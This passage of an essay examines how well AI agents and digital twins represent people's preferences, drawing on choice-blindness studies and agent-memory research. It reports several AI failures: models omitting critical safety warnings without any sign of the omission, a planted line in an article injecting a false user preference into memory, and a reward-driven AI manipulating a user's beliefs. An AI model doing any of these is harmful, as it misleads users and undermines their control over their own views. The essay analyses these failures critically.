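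Twelve people and five scenarios are not much evidence, and nobody measured how often the participants would change their own answers if asked again. One participant had opposed special tariffs for poorer households in the interview, so the agent opposed one in the later survey, but by then the participant was neutral. It's hard to call that the agent's mistake. The similarity among the agents is more convincing evidence of a fault, because every agent initially supported the special tariff when some of the people didn't, and people changing their minds wouldn't explain that.

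In another study, people gave their own answers first, so the twin couldn't sway them. In *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing*, Chan, Di and colleagues (2025) built twins of 88 Americans who answer surveys for pay. The twins ran on GPT-4o, an older model, and answered a question in the worker's place only when the model was confident, which was about half the time. On a seven-point scale, those answers differed from the worker's own by an average of 0.97 points. After comparing the two sets, 60.7% of the workers said the twin's suggestions often matched their choices, and 31.5% said they sometimes did. Only 5.7% fully trusted the twin. The workers seem to have judged the twin's accuracy sensibly, but to learn whether they endorsed its answers, the researchers would have had to ask which answer a worker would stand by when the two differed.

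People may also have to decide whether to trust an agent before it has done anything. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026), 267 Americans chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs and then wrote instructions for an agent that would make similar choices for them. One agent received a participant's choices and another received their instructions. Each participant then picked one of the two to act for them, with a cash bonus at stake. The agent with past choices matched 74% of the choices that people later made for themselves, and the agent with instructions matched 71%. An agent that knew nothing about the person matched 65%.

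The two agents tied for about a quarter of the participants. Among the rest, 56% had delegated to the better agent, which is not significantly more than the 50% expected by chance (p = 0.133). Most people had picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, so their mistakes came from wrong expectations. Those who chose the agent that followed their own instructions expected it to do better, but on average it did worse.

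That result is less damning than it seems, because with only 13 choices to predict, some agents probably came out ahead by one choice, partly by luck, and perhaps nobody could have picked the winners reliably. But it does mean that a person's decision to delegate to an agent is weak evidence of whether that agent represents her better than another would.

### When nobody objects

Companies will probably have much more data on complaints than on approval. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys et al., 2026) describes a public website where agents debate for their users. An agent interviews its user, keeps notes, and joins debates without asking her each time. It writes an opinion in her name and ranks the statements the group might adopt. She can edit or withdraw any of this, and a weekly email points her to something the agent did that another model flagged as possibly misrepresenting her.

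Of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the site, only 8 ever revised one. Low and colleagues treat this as a failure, because the site relies on users to catch its agents' mistakes and they hardly ever try. A company could present the same result as a 91% approval rate.

Low and colleagues also have reason to doubt that revisions were rare because the opinions were good. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes were more alike than opinions written after an interview on the topic (average similarity 0.745 versus 0.649). In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions written from notes began "Technical safety governance is". The shared opening may be only a matter of style, but they suspect that the model's own view of a topic was replacing the agent's information about its user. The few revisions are also hard to interpret, because the site doesn't record whether a user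 was correcting her agent or had changed her mind.

A user who ignores the weekly email has only been *silent*, perhaps because she never opened it. Joan read her agent's letter and pressed the button under it, so she *accepted* it. To give it her *considered endorsement*, she would also have to understand the letter, think about the objections to it, and still stand by it some weeks later. Kanwal and Tran define reflective endorsement in a similar way, except that they have the person judge a whole course of events. Most of the evidence so far concerns silence or acceptance.

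### Defending a choice one did not make

Acceptance would be good evidence if people reliably noticed when someone attributed the wrong choice to them. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) tested this in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* by showing 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asking which face in each pair was more attractive. For some pairs, the experimenter then handed people the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. For three pairs, he secretly handed them the other photograph instead.

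People noticed 46 of the 354 swaps at the time, or 13%. Counting suspicions they mentioned afterwards, they noticed at most 26%. They did no better when the two women looked quite different, so similarity between the faces doesn't explain the misses. Most people were as confident and detailed in explaining a choice they hadn't made as in explaining their real choices. Some gave reasons that fitted only the photograph in their hand, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde. Others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as a smile when the woman in the new photograph looked solemn. The researchers called the effect *choice blindness*.

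*Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall et al., 2010) reports a similar result for jam and tea. People tasted or smelled two samples and picked one. The researchers then secretly gave them the other sample and asked them to explain their choice while trying it. People noticed no more than a third of the swaps.

The effect also occurs with moral opinions, where a mistake matters more than it does with jam. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with moral statements on a nine-point scale. When a participant turned the page, a slip of paper carrying some of the original statements stuck to the back of the clipboard, leaving her ratings beside reversed versions. If she had agreed that governments should be forbidden to monitor people's email on a large scale, she now appeared to have agreed that they should be permitted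 to. The experimenter then asked her to read the statement aloud and explain her rating. Most participants (69%) accepted at least one of two reversals, and many argued well for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier. People with stronger opinions on a statement noticed more often, but they still missed 31% of the reversals when their ratings were at either end of the scale. Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, altered people's answers to a political survey during a Swedish election campaign, and people noticed no more than 22% of the changes.

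Companies train language models partly on people's judgments of which of two responses is better. In a more recent experiment, described in *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) gave 50 people this task and asked them to justify their choices. In 200 cases, the page where they did this showed the response they had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it. People didn't notice in 91% of these cases. One participant had picked a reasonable account of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the other response, which said that Lucifer is a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

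Joan's agent could therefore have written the opposite letter, and she might have pressed the same button. Even if she had explained why she agreed with that letter, her explanation wouldn't prove it was what she wanted, because people in these experiments explained choices they had never made.

People who accept a false answer as their own may still have opinions of their own. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* reports that the vast majority of participants could still reproduce their original rating, including those who had accepted a false one. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017), conducted in Argentina, found that people were less confident about altered political answers even when they didn't notice the change, and that their voting intentions stayed the same. In Wu's experiment,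 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, though they didn't object to most of them.

How often people notice also seems to depend on whether they expect mistakes. *Depolarizing American voters* describes two experiments with altered political surveys. People corrected 12% of the altered answers in the first, which used a paper trick, and 41% in the second, which didn't. The experiments differed in several ways, but one possible explanation is that people expect computers to go wrong sometimes and don't expect the questions on a paper form to change. Joan knows that language models make mistakes, so she may read her agent's letter more suspiciously than people in a park read their own survey answers. But the people who helped build their own energy agents mostly came away trusting them.

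### When the person has no view to compare

Joan can at least compare a letter about her road with what she already thinks. She has never heard of the street stewards, so a letter about them may stop her from realising that she has no opinion of them yet to compare it with.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered hard questions about details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers picked questions that their AI tool almost always got wrong. In one experiment, people declined to answer 44% of the time without the tool and 3% of the time when they could consult it. In another, the advice appeared whether or not people wanted it, and the rate of declining fell from 35% to 1%.

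People with access to the tool also became more confident and less accurate. In the experiment that measured both, average confidence rose from 30 to 76 when no money was at stake, while correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. Paying people for right answers and fining them for wrong ones made them consult the tool less. But even with these incentives and a reminder before every question, people declined to answer only 8% of the time when they had the tool, compared with 41% when they didn't.

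These experiments asked about facts, and a preference can't be wrong in the way that an answer about the colour of a uniform can. They also didn't ask anyone to approve an opinion. Still, fewer people will probably say they have no view if a form opens with "Your agent supports the street stewards. Do you agree?" than if it asks what they think. The form would then record endorsements from people who had no opinion. Researchers can reduce this problem by offering "I have no view" as an answer and by asking people the question before showing them what the agent chose, as Chan and colleagues did.

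### What a reversed answer would score

Researchers could measure how cheap acceptance is by using the psychologists' trick. Suppose they show people a list of answers and ask which ones they would stand by. Half are what their twins really chose. The researchers have reversed the other half, so that if the twin chose "support", the list has "oppose". People endorse 85% of their twins' real answers and 70% of the reversed ones. (The figures are invented.)

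People endorsed what their twins chose 85% of the time, but they also endorsed the opposite 70% of the time. Only the 15-point difference shows that they recognised their own preferences in the twins' choices, so the 85% alone is not good evidence that the twins know what people want.

The two figures also limit how many questions people could have had a view about. Suppose that, for each question, a person either would or wouldn't accept each version. Since 85 and 70 add up to 155, people would accept both versions on at least 55% of the questions. They would accept only the twin's answer on at most 30%, because they refuse the opposite only 30% of the time. They may accept only the opposite on up to 15%.

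A defender of the endorsement test can reply that people's rejections are still informative, and the example supports this. Half the answers on the list are real, and an endorsed answer is real with probability 85/(85 + 70), or only about 55%. A rejected answer is reversed with probability 30/(30 + 15), or about 67%. People who accept nearly everything usually need a reason to refuse. In Fell's interviews, one participant complained that the agent's "yes" to a new tariff had missed a "50/50 grey area view". That complaint revealed a fault in the agent that the ten high ratings did not.

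The defender might also say that it doesn't matter whether Joan held a view before she read it in her agent's letter. If she settles what she wants partly by making up her mind, she can do so while reading. One of Fell's participants had opposed automatic control of household appliances. After reading the agent's answer, the participant realised that their real objection was to control by outsiders, and that they would welcome controls run by the household. That looks like progress, and a good conversation with a friend might have had the same result.

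This is a fair point about what the person wants now. It doesn't show that the agent knew it in advance, which matters if the agent writes to the council first and tells Joan afterwards. A view she picks up from her agent may also reflect only the last thing she read. She can test it by hearing the case against it and waiting to see whether she still holds it. An endorsement that survives both is much stronger evidence of what she wants than one she gives immediately.

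### A sounder test

A better test would begin by asking people for their own answers, with "I have no view" among the options. Some weeks later, the researchers would show each participant a mix of their own earlier answers, answers from their twin, and answers from a twin built for a stranger, without saying which were which. The researchers would reverse some of the answers, and rewrite all of them in the same style so that participants couldn't recognize their own phrasing. For each answer, participants would say whether they would be content for it to go out as their view, and how confident they were. The Argentine results suggest that these confidence ratings may reveal doubts that the yes-or-no answers don't.

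The stranger's twin is included because people can recognise an answer without recognising it as their own. People would also endorse a model that gave everyone the popular answer more often than one that gave the opposite answer. Suppose a stranger's twin gives the same answer as Joan's on four questions out of five. If people endorse those shared answers 85% of the time and the others 70%, they will endorse 0.8 × 85 + 0.2 × 70, or 82%, of what the stranger's twin chose. Only three points of the 85 then depend on building a twin for the right person.

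People would judge the answers immediately, again after reading the best arguments against each answer, and again several weeks later. The table continues the invented example.

| Source of the answer | Endorsed at once | After counterarguments | Six weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's own earlier answer | 90% | 80% | 82% |
| Her twin | 85% | 75% | 76% |
| A stranger's twin | 82% | 68% | 68% |
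| Her twin, reversed | 70% | 40% | 36% |

In this example, the later judgments are much better evidence that the twin captured something, even though people's endorsement of their twins' answers falls from 85% to 76% over time. The difference in endorsement between the real and the reversed answers grows from 15 points to 40, and the twin's lead over the stranger's twin grows from 3 points to 8. A company that reported only the endorsement rate for its twins' answers would seem to have a worse product. If the difference between real and reversed answers had shrunk to nothing, the early 15 points would have reflected only a first impression.

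The judgment straight after the counterarguments can't replace the later one. In *Neural correlates of maintaining one's political beliefs in the face of counterevidence*, people read challenges to statements they believed and rated the statements again about seven weeks later. Belief in the non-political statements fell by 1.28 points at first, but by the end was only 0.75 below where it had started. Belief in the political statements hardly moved, with drops of 0.31 and 0.20. People might therefore stand by a twin's political answers after reading the counterarguments out of stubbornness rather than reflection. It would help to have Joan put the opposing argument in her own words before she gives her verdict.

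The test could also change the opinions it is meant to measure. Wu points to earlier experiments in which people's later choices followed the swapped ones. If Joan accepts a reversed answer on the first day, she may still hold it six weeks later because the researchers showed it to her. To check for this, the researchers could save some questions for the last session. If people endorse reversed answers they saw earlier more often than new ones, the test has changed some minds. Whatever they find, the researchers should tell people at the end which answers were reversed.

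Unlike the choice blindness experiments, this test doesn't require deceiving anyone. The researchers can say at the start that the list mixes answers from several sources and that some are wrong. But the warning will make people more careful. Johansson and colleagues set aside everything after a participant first noticed a swap, because suspicious people look harder. Joan will probably catch fewer mistakes when skimming her agent's letters on the bus than when taking part in the test.

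With enough participants, the test could show whether one way of building twins is better than another. It is less suited to checking Joan's own twin. If she judges 20 real answers and 20 reversed ones on the first day, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.85 × 0.15/20 + 0.70 × 0.30/20) ≈ 0.13,

or 13 points, so a 15-point difference could easily be luck. To bring the error down to 5 points, she would have to judge about 135 answers of each kind. Six weeks later, 20 of each might be enough, because a difference of 40 points would stand out clearly. But by then she could have made up her mind about the road and written to the council herself.

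## Could an agent built on past answers keep a person's opinions from changing?

If Joan does write to the council in favour of closing the road, her personal agent may have no record of the letter. Its file still contains her old "no". The next time the council asks residents about traffic, the agent could object again in her name, and she might not find out until a councillor asks which of the two letters reflects her view.

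In this case Joan has changed her mind and the agent hasn't kept up. An agent could also make her less likely to change her mind at all. If it chooses what she reads based on the old "no", she may rarely come across a reason to reconsider. And if it keeps describing her as someone who opposes road closures, she may come to believe it. The evidence for these three mechanisms varies a lot in quality, and a remedy for one may do nothing about the others.

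### Acting on a view the user has dropped

Suppose Joan's agent starts with correct records of 100 of her settled opinions. Each year she drops 5% of those she still holds, never returns to them, and doesn't correct the agent. After five years, about 77 of the records (100 × 0.95⁵) are still right and about 23 are out of date.

A two-week retest can't show how quickly a person's opinions change for good. At 5% a year, Joan would drop only 1 − 0.95^(2/52), or 0.2%, of her opinions in two weeks. Park's participants answered about 20% of the questions differently after that interval, so wavering would completely hide the lasting changes. If Joan dropped 20% a year instead, the two-week figure would still be under 1%, but after five years 67 of the records would be out of date rather than 23. An agent could start with the same normalized accuracy in both cases.

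The 5% is invented, and real changes probably don't happen at a steady rate. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Participants named an experience they had planned, rated six preferences it might affect, and rated them again two weeks later. After 17.5% of the events that went ahead, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. That figure includes some ordinary wavering, and nearly all the participants were under 40. But it suggests that an event in a user's life could make many of an agent's records out of date at once.

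Li and colleagues also tested whether language models detect such changes. They generated six months of conversations between simulated users and an assistant. One user enjoys Socratic discussion until she becomes a chief executive, after which she wants direct advice but never says so. The model has to choose among five replies, one of which suits her new preference and another her old one. The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, chose correctly on 53% of the questions, which the researchers had selected to be hard.

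All 25 models did worse on preferences that had changed, but only by 2.7 percentage points on average, so most of their difficulty had other causes. When they were wrong, they chose the outdated reply 29% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if their errors were spread evenly. Nearly all of that excess came from questions written by one of the three models that generated the conversations.

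In a smaller but more convincing experiment, the researchers gave two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, only the relevant conversations, including the one about the life event. The models answered 27% and 58% of the questions correctly. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised the scores to 49% and 69%. On a sample of 60 questions, the majority of three human annotators inferred the new preference from the event 87% of the time. An agent might therefore see in Joan's calendar that she now walks a grandchild to school every morning and still object to closing the road.

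### Why she might not correct it

Joan could tell the agent that she has changed her mind, but users seldom make such corrections, as the rare revisions on HABERMOLT showed. They may not expect their opinions to change. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 for *The End of History Illusion* (2013). In one study, 7,130 people named their favourite music, food, hobby and type of holiday, and their best friend. Some said whether each had been the same ten years earlier, and others predicted whether each would be the same in ten years. People predicted fewer changes for the coming decade than people ten years older reported for the past decade.

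In another study, one group said how much they would pay to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, and another said how much they would pay to see the band they had loved ten years earlier play that week. The first group said they would pay 61% more. Christian Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, points out that the second group had already heard their band's later albums. He also objects that the researchers didn't follow the same people over time, so the older participants may have exaggerated how much they had changed.

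Quoidbach and colleagues anticipated the worry that people misremember how much they have changed. In a separate long-term study, the agreement between people's personality scores ten years apart was 0.52, on a scale where 1 means no change. In their own survey, the agreement was 0.51 between present and remembered scores and 0.65 between present and predicted scores. This suggests that people remembered about the right amount of change and predicted too little, although the two studies used different questionnaires.

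The science writer Berreby reports a different objection from the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg, that someone can expect to change and still be right to predict "no change" for each particular taste. If each of five tastes independently has a 30% chance of changing, "the same" is the best prediction for every one, yet the chance that at least one changes is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. This doesn't fully explain why people underestimated change, because they also did so when the researchers asked how much they would change "as a person".

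Later evidence is mixed. Harris and Busseri (*Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?*, 2019) used data that did follow the same people, and concluded that most of them predicted their future life satisfaction accurately or expected too much change. Quoidbach and colleagues (*Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*) analysed the same data and concluded the opposite. Wright, Krämer and colleagues (*Personality traits are less stable than people think*, 2026) found that Americans expect personality to change less over a lifetime than almost anything else they were asked about, but records of about 167,000 people showed that it changes at least as much as life satisfaction, health and income. None of these studies measured political or practical opinions like Joan's.

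For a personal agent, it may not matter who is right. In the example with 100 opinions, each has a 77% chance of lasting five years. If the agent asked Joan about them one at a time, she could reasonably expect each to last, but about 23 would not. So even if she knew how many of her opinions were likely to change, she could leave the agent uncorrected because she couldn't tell in advance which ones she would drop.

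### Choosing what the user sees

Suppose Joan asks her agent for a monthly selection of local news. Because of her old "no", it picks 16 stories that count against closing the road and 4 that count in favour. She finds half of each kind useful and marks them, 8 against and 2 in favour. If the agent only counts the marks, it finds that 80% of the stories she marked oppose closure. This seems to confirm her old answer, so the agent picks the same mix next month. But she found both kinds useful equally often, which the agent would have seen if it had divided her marks for each kind by the number of stories of that kind it showed her.

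There is good evidence that a stored preference can change what an assistant tells its user. In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) gave five models 100 everyday questions and varied only what the assistant remembered about the person asking. In one question, a user with an attached garage asks where to put a generator out of the rain, and a good answer warns about carbon monoxide. Adding the line "Prefers short, simple answers" to the assistant's memory raised the share of answers that left out something critical from 16% to 64% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and from 4% to 12% for GPT-6 Luna. At least 78% of these incomplete answers gave no sign that anything was missing.

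Twenty of the questions depended on the user's own values, such as which kind of life insurance to buy. When the memory was neutral, the models almost never chose for the user. When it included the line about short answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite picked an option without explaining the trade-off 38% of the time, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so 33% of the time. So if Joan once told her agent to keep things brief, it might later answer her question about the road with a recommendation and leave out the considerations that could have changed her mind.

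Cahyono tested models, not people, so the study can't show whether anyone's opinions stay the same as a result. The nearest evidence comes from *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), which simulates how people and language models could entrench each other's mistaken beliefs when they learn from one another and people trust the models too much. In the simulations, the group's beliefs became more alike. In real chat logs, the range of concepts in people's conversations narrowed around the release of some new model versions, which the paper treats as partial support. But a new version may also change who uses a chatbot and for what. The paper is also about beliefs across a population, which could become more uniform even if individuals often changed their minds. Nobody seems to have tracked individual users long enough to show that an old record narrowed the selection they were given, and that this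 preserved an opinion that would otherwise have changed.

### Accepting the agent's description

An agent could also tell Joan, "You've generally opposed road closures." She might take this as information about herself and answer the next survey to match. The agent would then store her answer as new evidence that the description was right. Some of this is plausible, because people in experiments on choice blindness defended answers they hadn't given, and some of Fell's participants moved towards their agents' views.

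In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) tested how people behave when they believe an AI has predicted their choice. Participants could take both Box A and Box B, or only Box B. Box A held $1. Box B held $3 if an AI had predicted that the person would take only Box B, and nothing otherwise. The contents were already fixed, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more. In the largest of the four experiments, 42% to 45% of people took only Box B, compared with 15% when a random device had determined its contents.

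Many people act as though an AI may have correctly predicted what they will do, even though the researchers gave them no evidence that it could and no AI made a prediction. The effect isn't specific to AI, since predictions by human experts had a somewhat larger effect in imagined scenarios. But participants chose without seeing the prediction, so they had no description of themselves to adopt.

In another experiment, people played five rounds and saw the prediction after each. Those facing an AI that always predicted they would take both boxes increasingly did so, while the choices of those facing one that always predicted they would take only Box B didn't shift. Overall, the accuracy of the predictions rose from 51% to 59%, which Naito and Shirado compare to a self-fulfilling prophecy. A simpler explanation is that people in the first group kept finding Box B empty, which gave them a good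 reason to take the certain dollar as well, whatever they thought of the predictor.

A simulation of a person can also lead her to consider more options. Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, asked 192 young Americans about a decision they were facing, such as whether to become a doctor or an engineer. Some then talked to one or more simulations of themselves, 30 years older, who had made a particular choice. One group met a future self for each of their two options, plus one for a third option that the system had derived from their goals, such as becoming a professor of bioengineering. Afterwards 20% of that group preferred the third option, while 2.7% of a control group, who had thought about the decision alone, preferred something other than their original two.

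That is 8 people out of 40 against 1 out of 37, and nobody had suggested a third option to the control group. The researchers also designed every future self to describe a life that had gone well. Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that a model of a person must keep her opinions from changing. The effect seems to depend on what the model presents. People who met only one future self switched to its option about twice as often as people in the control group, but those differences could be due to chance.

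### Agents that vote

Out-of-date records would matter more if agents took part in elections. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, propose that each citizen could train an agent to represent them on individual policies, and potentially to vote on their behalf. In an ordinary election, someone who likes one candidate's plans for pharmacies and the other's plans for taxes has to choose one candidate's whole programme. An agent could express a view on each proposal without the citizen studying them all.

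The researchers tested the idea on 8,719 choices that 267 Brazilians made between pairs of proposals from the two main candidates' 2022 programmes. They trained six models on the choices of half the participants, then used the models to predict the other half's choices from facts such as age, education and political leaning. The best model was right 77% of the time and three others about 70%, compared with 50% for guessing. In 21 of 24 comparisons, the models were more accurate than assuming that people always favour proposals from the candidate on their own side.

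A model working from such facts would cast the same vote for everyone who shared them, so these models aren't yet agents for individuals. They were also more accurate for liberals and for people with degrees, and in some cases swapping the order of two proposals changed more than 30% of the predictions. Gudiño and colleagues say such models aren't ready for use in a real system.

Lazar and Manuali (2024) object in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* that systems like this one treat people's preferences as static, because they extrapolate from an initial survey. This objection would apply even to accurate agents. Suppose 550 of a town's 1,000 residents oppose closing a road and 450 support it. If 5% of the remaining opponents change their minds each year and no supporters do, supporters will outnumber opponents 574 to 426 after five years. Agents built on the original answers would still vote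 550 to 450 against the closure.

Lazar and Manuali accept that developers could solve this by consulting people repeatedly. They think a deeper problem is that people lose the chance to change their minds by engaging with those who disagree with them. They value this engagement partly because it leads to better-considered preferences, and partly for its own sake, since citizens who come to see an issue from each other's point of view can get closer to a common will.

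That objection is stronger against replacing public meetings than against replacing ballots, since people can vote without talking to anyone who disagrees with them. An agent that votes on dozens of proposals nobody would otherwise have asked about doesn't replace any discussion, but it could remove a reason to have one. Joan talked to the shopkeeper and the couple opposite because the council had asked her a question, and she might not have if her agent had already answered it.

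### When an old record helps

An agent that always followed its user's latest words would cause problems too. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. She later tells it to disregard this and order fast food. If she is just tired and hungry, the old instruction is probably the better guide to what she wants, since she gave it for moments like this. But if she has reconsidered how she wants to live, the assistant would be holding her to a view she has dropped by refusing.

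A record that is hard to change also gives some protection against outsiders. Cahyono had models summarise a news article containing one line addressed to AI assistants. Because of that line, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V4 Pro saved a dislike of warnings as the user's own preference every time, and most of their later answers left out something critical. Claude Haiku 5.5 never saved the line. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) studies how planted text can shift the outcome when language models mediate a political discussion, extending the work on voting agents to this kind of attack.

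Developers might try to avoid both problems by having the agent predict how its user's opinions will change. But an agent that expected Joan to favour closure by June might show her stories in favour of it, and so cause the change it had predicted. Carroll and colleagues show that the choice of training goal can encourage this. In their example, an AI can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob doesn't want this, so he rates the first step at −100, but once he has changed, he rates each further step at +100. If the AI's goal is to satisfy whatever preferences Bob has at the time, three steps score −100 + 100 + 100 = +100, and influencing him is the best policy whenever there are more than two steps.

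Judging everything by Bob's original preferences would protect him here, but it would fail someone who would be better off without his original preferences. A therapy chatbot trained on what a patient approves of today might keep encouraging unhealthy habits of thought that he would otherwise have come to question. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". They compared eight ways of deciding which of a person's preferences should count, and each either risked undesirable influence or was so cautious that the AI could do nothing in many situations. They find it somewhat reassuring that people manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of how to do it.

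### Keeping the record up to date

The simplest remedy for old records is to give each one an expiry date and ask again when it expires. If Joan's agent checked all 100 opinions once a year, two or three would be out of date on average, compared with about 12 if it checked every five years. But if her answers waver as much as those of Park's participants, she would answer around 20 questions differently at each yearly check, though only about 5 of her opinions would really have changed. When an answer changes, the agent should therefore repeat the question a few weeks later before replacing the old answer, and act on neither answer in the meantime.

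Answering 100 questions a year is tedious, so it makes sense for the agent to ask again sooner about specific proposals than about broad leanings, and to ask again after events that could have changed several opinions together. It also makes sense to ask after the agent has done something the user may regret, although that would be too late for a letter to the council. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a test of agents' memory, includes simulated users who revise a preference after seeing the consequences of what their agent did.

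Agents also need to recognize which old answers no longer apply. In one example from *VitaBench 2.0* (2026), a memory that deleted a user's old tastes, such as spicy food, served her better than one that only searched past records. But deletion can go wrong, because some people switch back and forth between preferences and others hold two at once for different situations. *CAPTURE* (2026), which tests whether agents can tell real changes of preference from corrupted memories, includes both kinds of people. Joan might want the road closed during term and open in August, and an agent that deleted one wish whenever she expressed the other would be wrong for part of every year.

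*CAPTURE* also sensibly counts only what the user says, never what the assistant says, as evidence of her preferences. This rule stops an agent from treating its own description of Joan as confirmation. The rule doesn't help once Joan starts repeating that description herself, so the agent should ask for her current view before reminding her of the old one.

Expiry dates do little when an agent filters what its user sees, because Joan may sincerely repeat an opinion she has had no chance to reconsider. The agent could include some stories chosen without reference to her file. Cahyono tried having models first list what the user had to know and only then take her profile into account. In four of the five models, this restored more of the missing information than simply telling them not to leave out anything important.

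When Joan corrects her agent, it should find out whether it got her wrong or she changed her mind. If it got her wrong, anything it inferred from the mistaken record is also suspect, and she may want to withdraw letters it has already sent. If she changed her mind, the record was right at the time, and the agent should check whether related opinions have changed too. She may not remember which it was, so the agent should keep her original words with their date and show them to her after she has answered. If she recognises her old "no" as what she thought then, the first letter can stand as her view at the time, and she only needs to send the council a new one.
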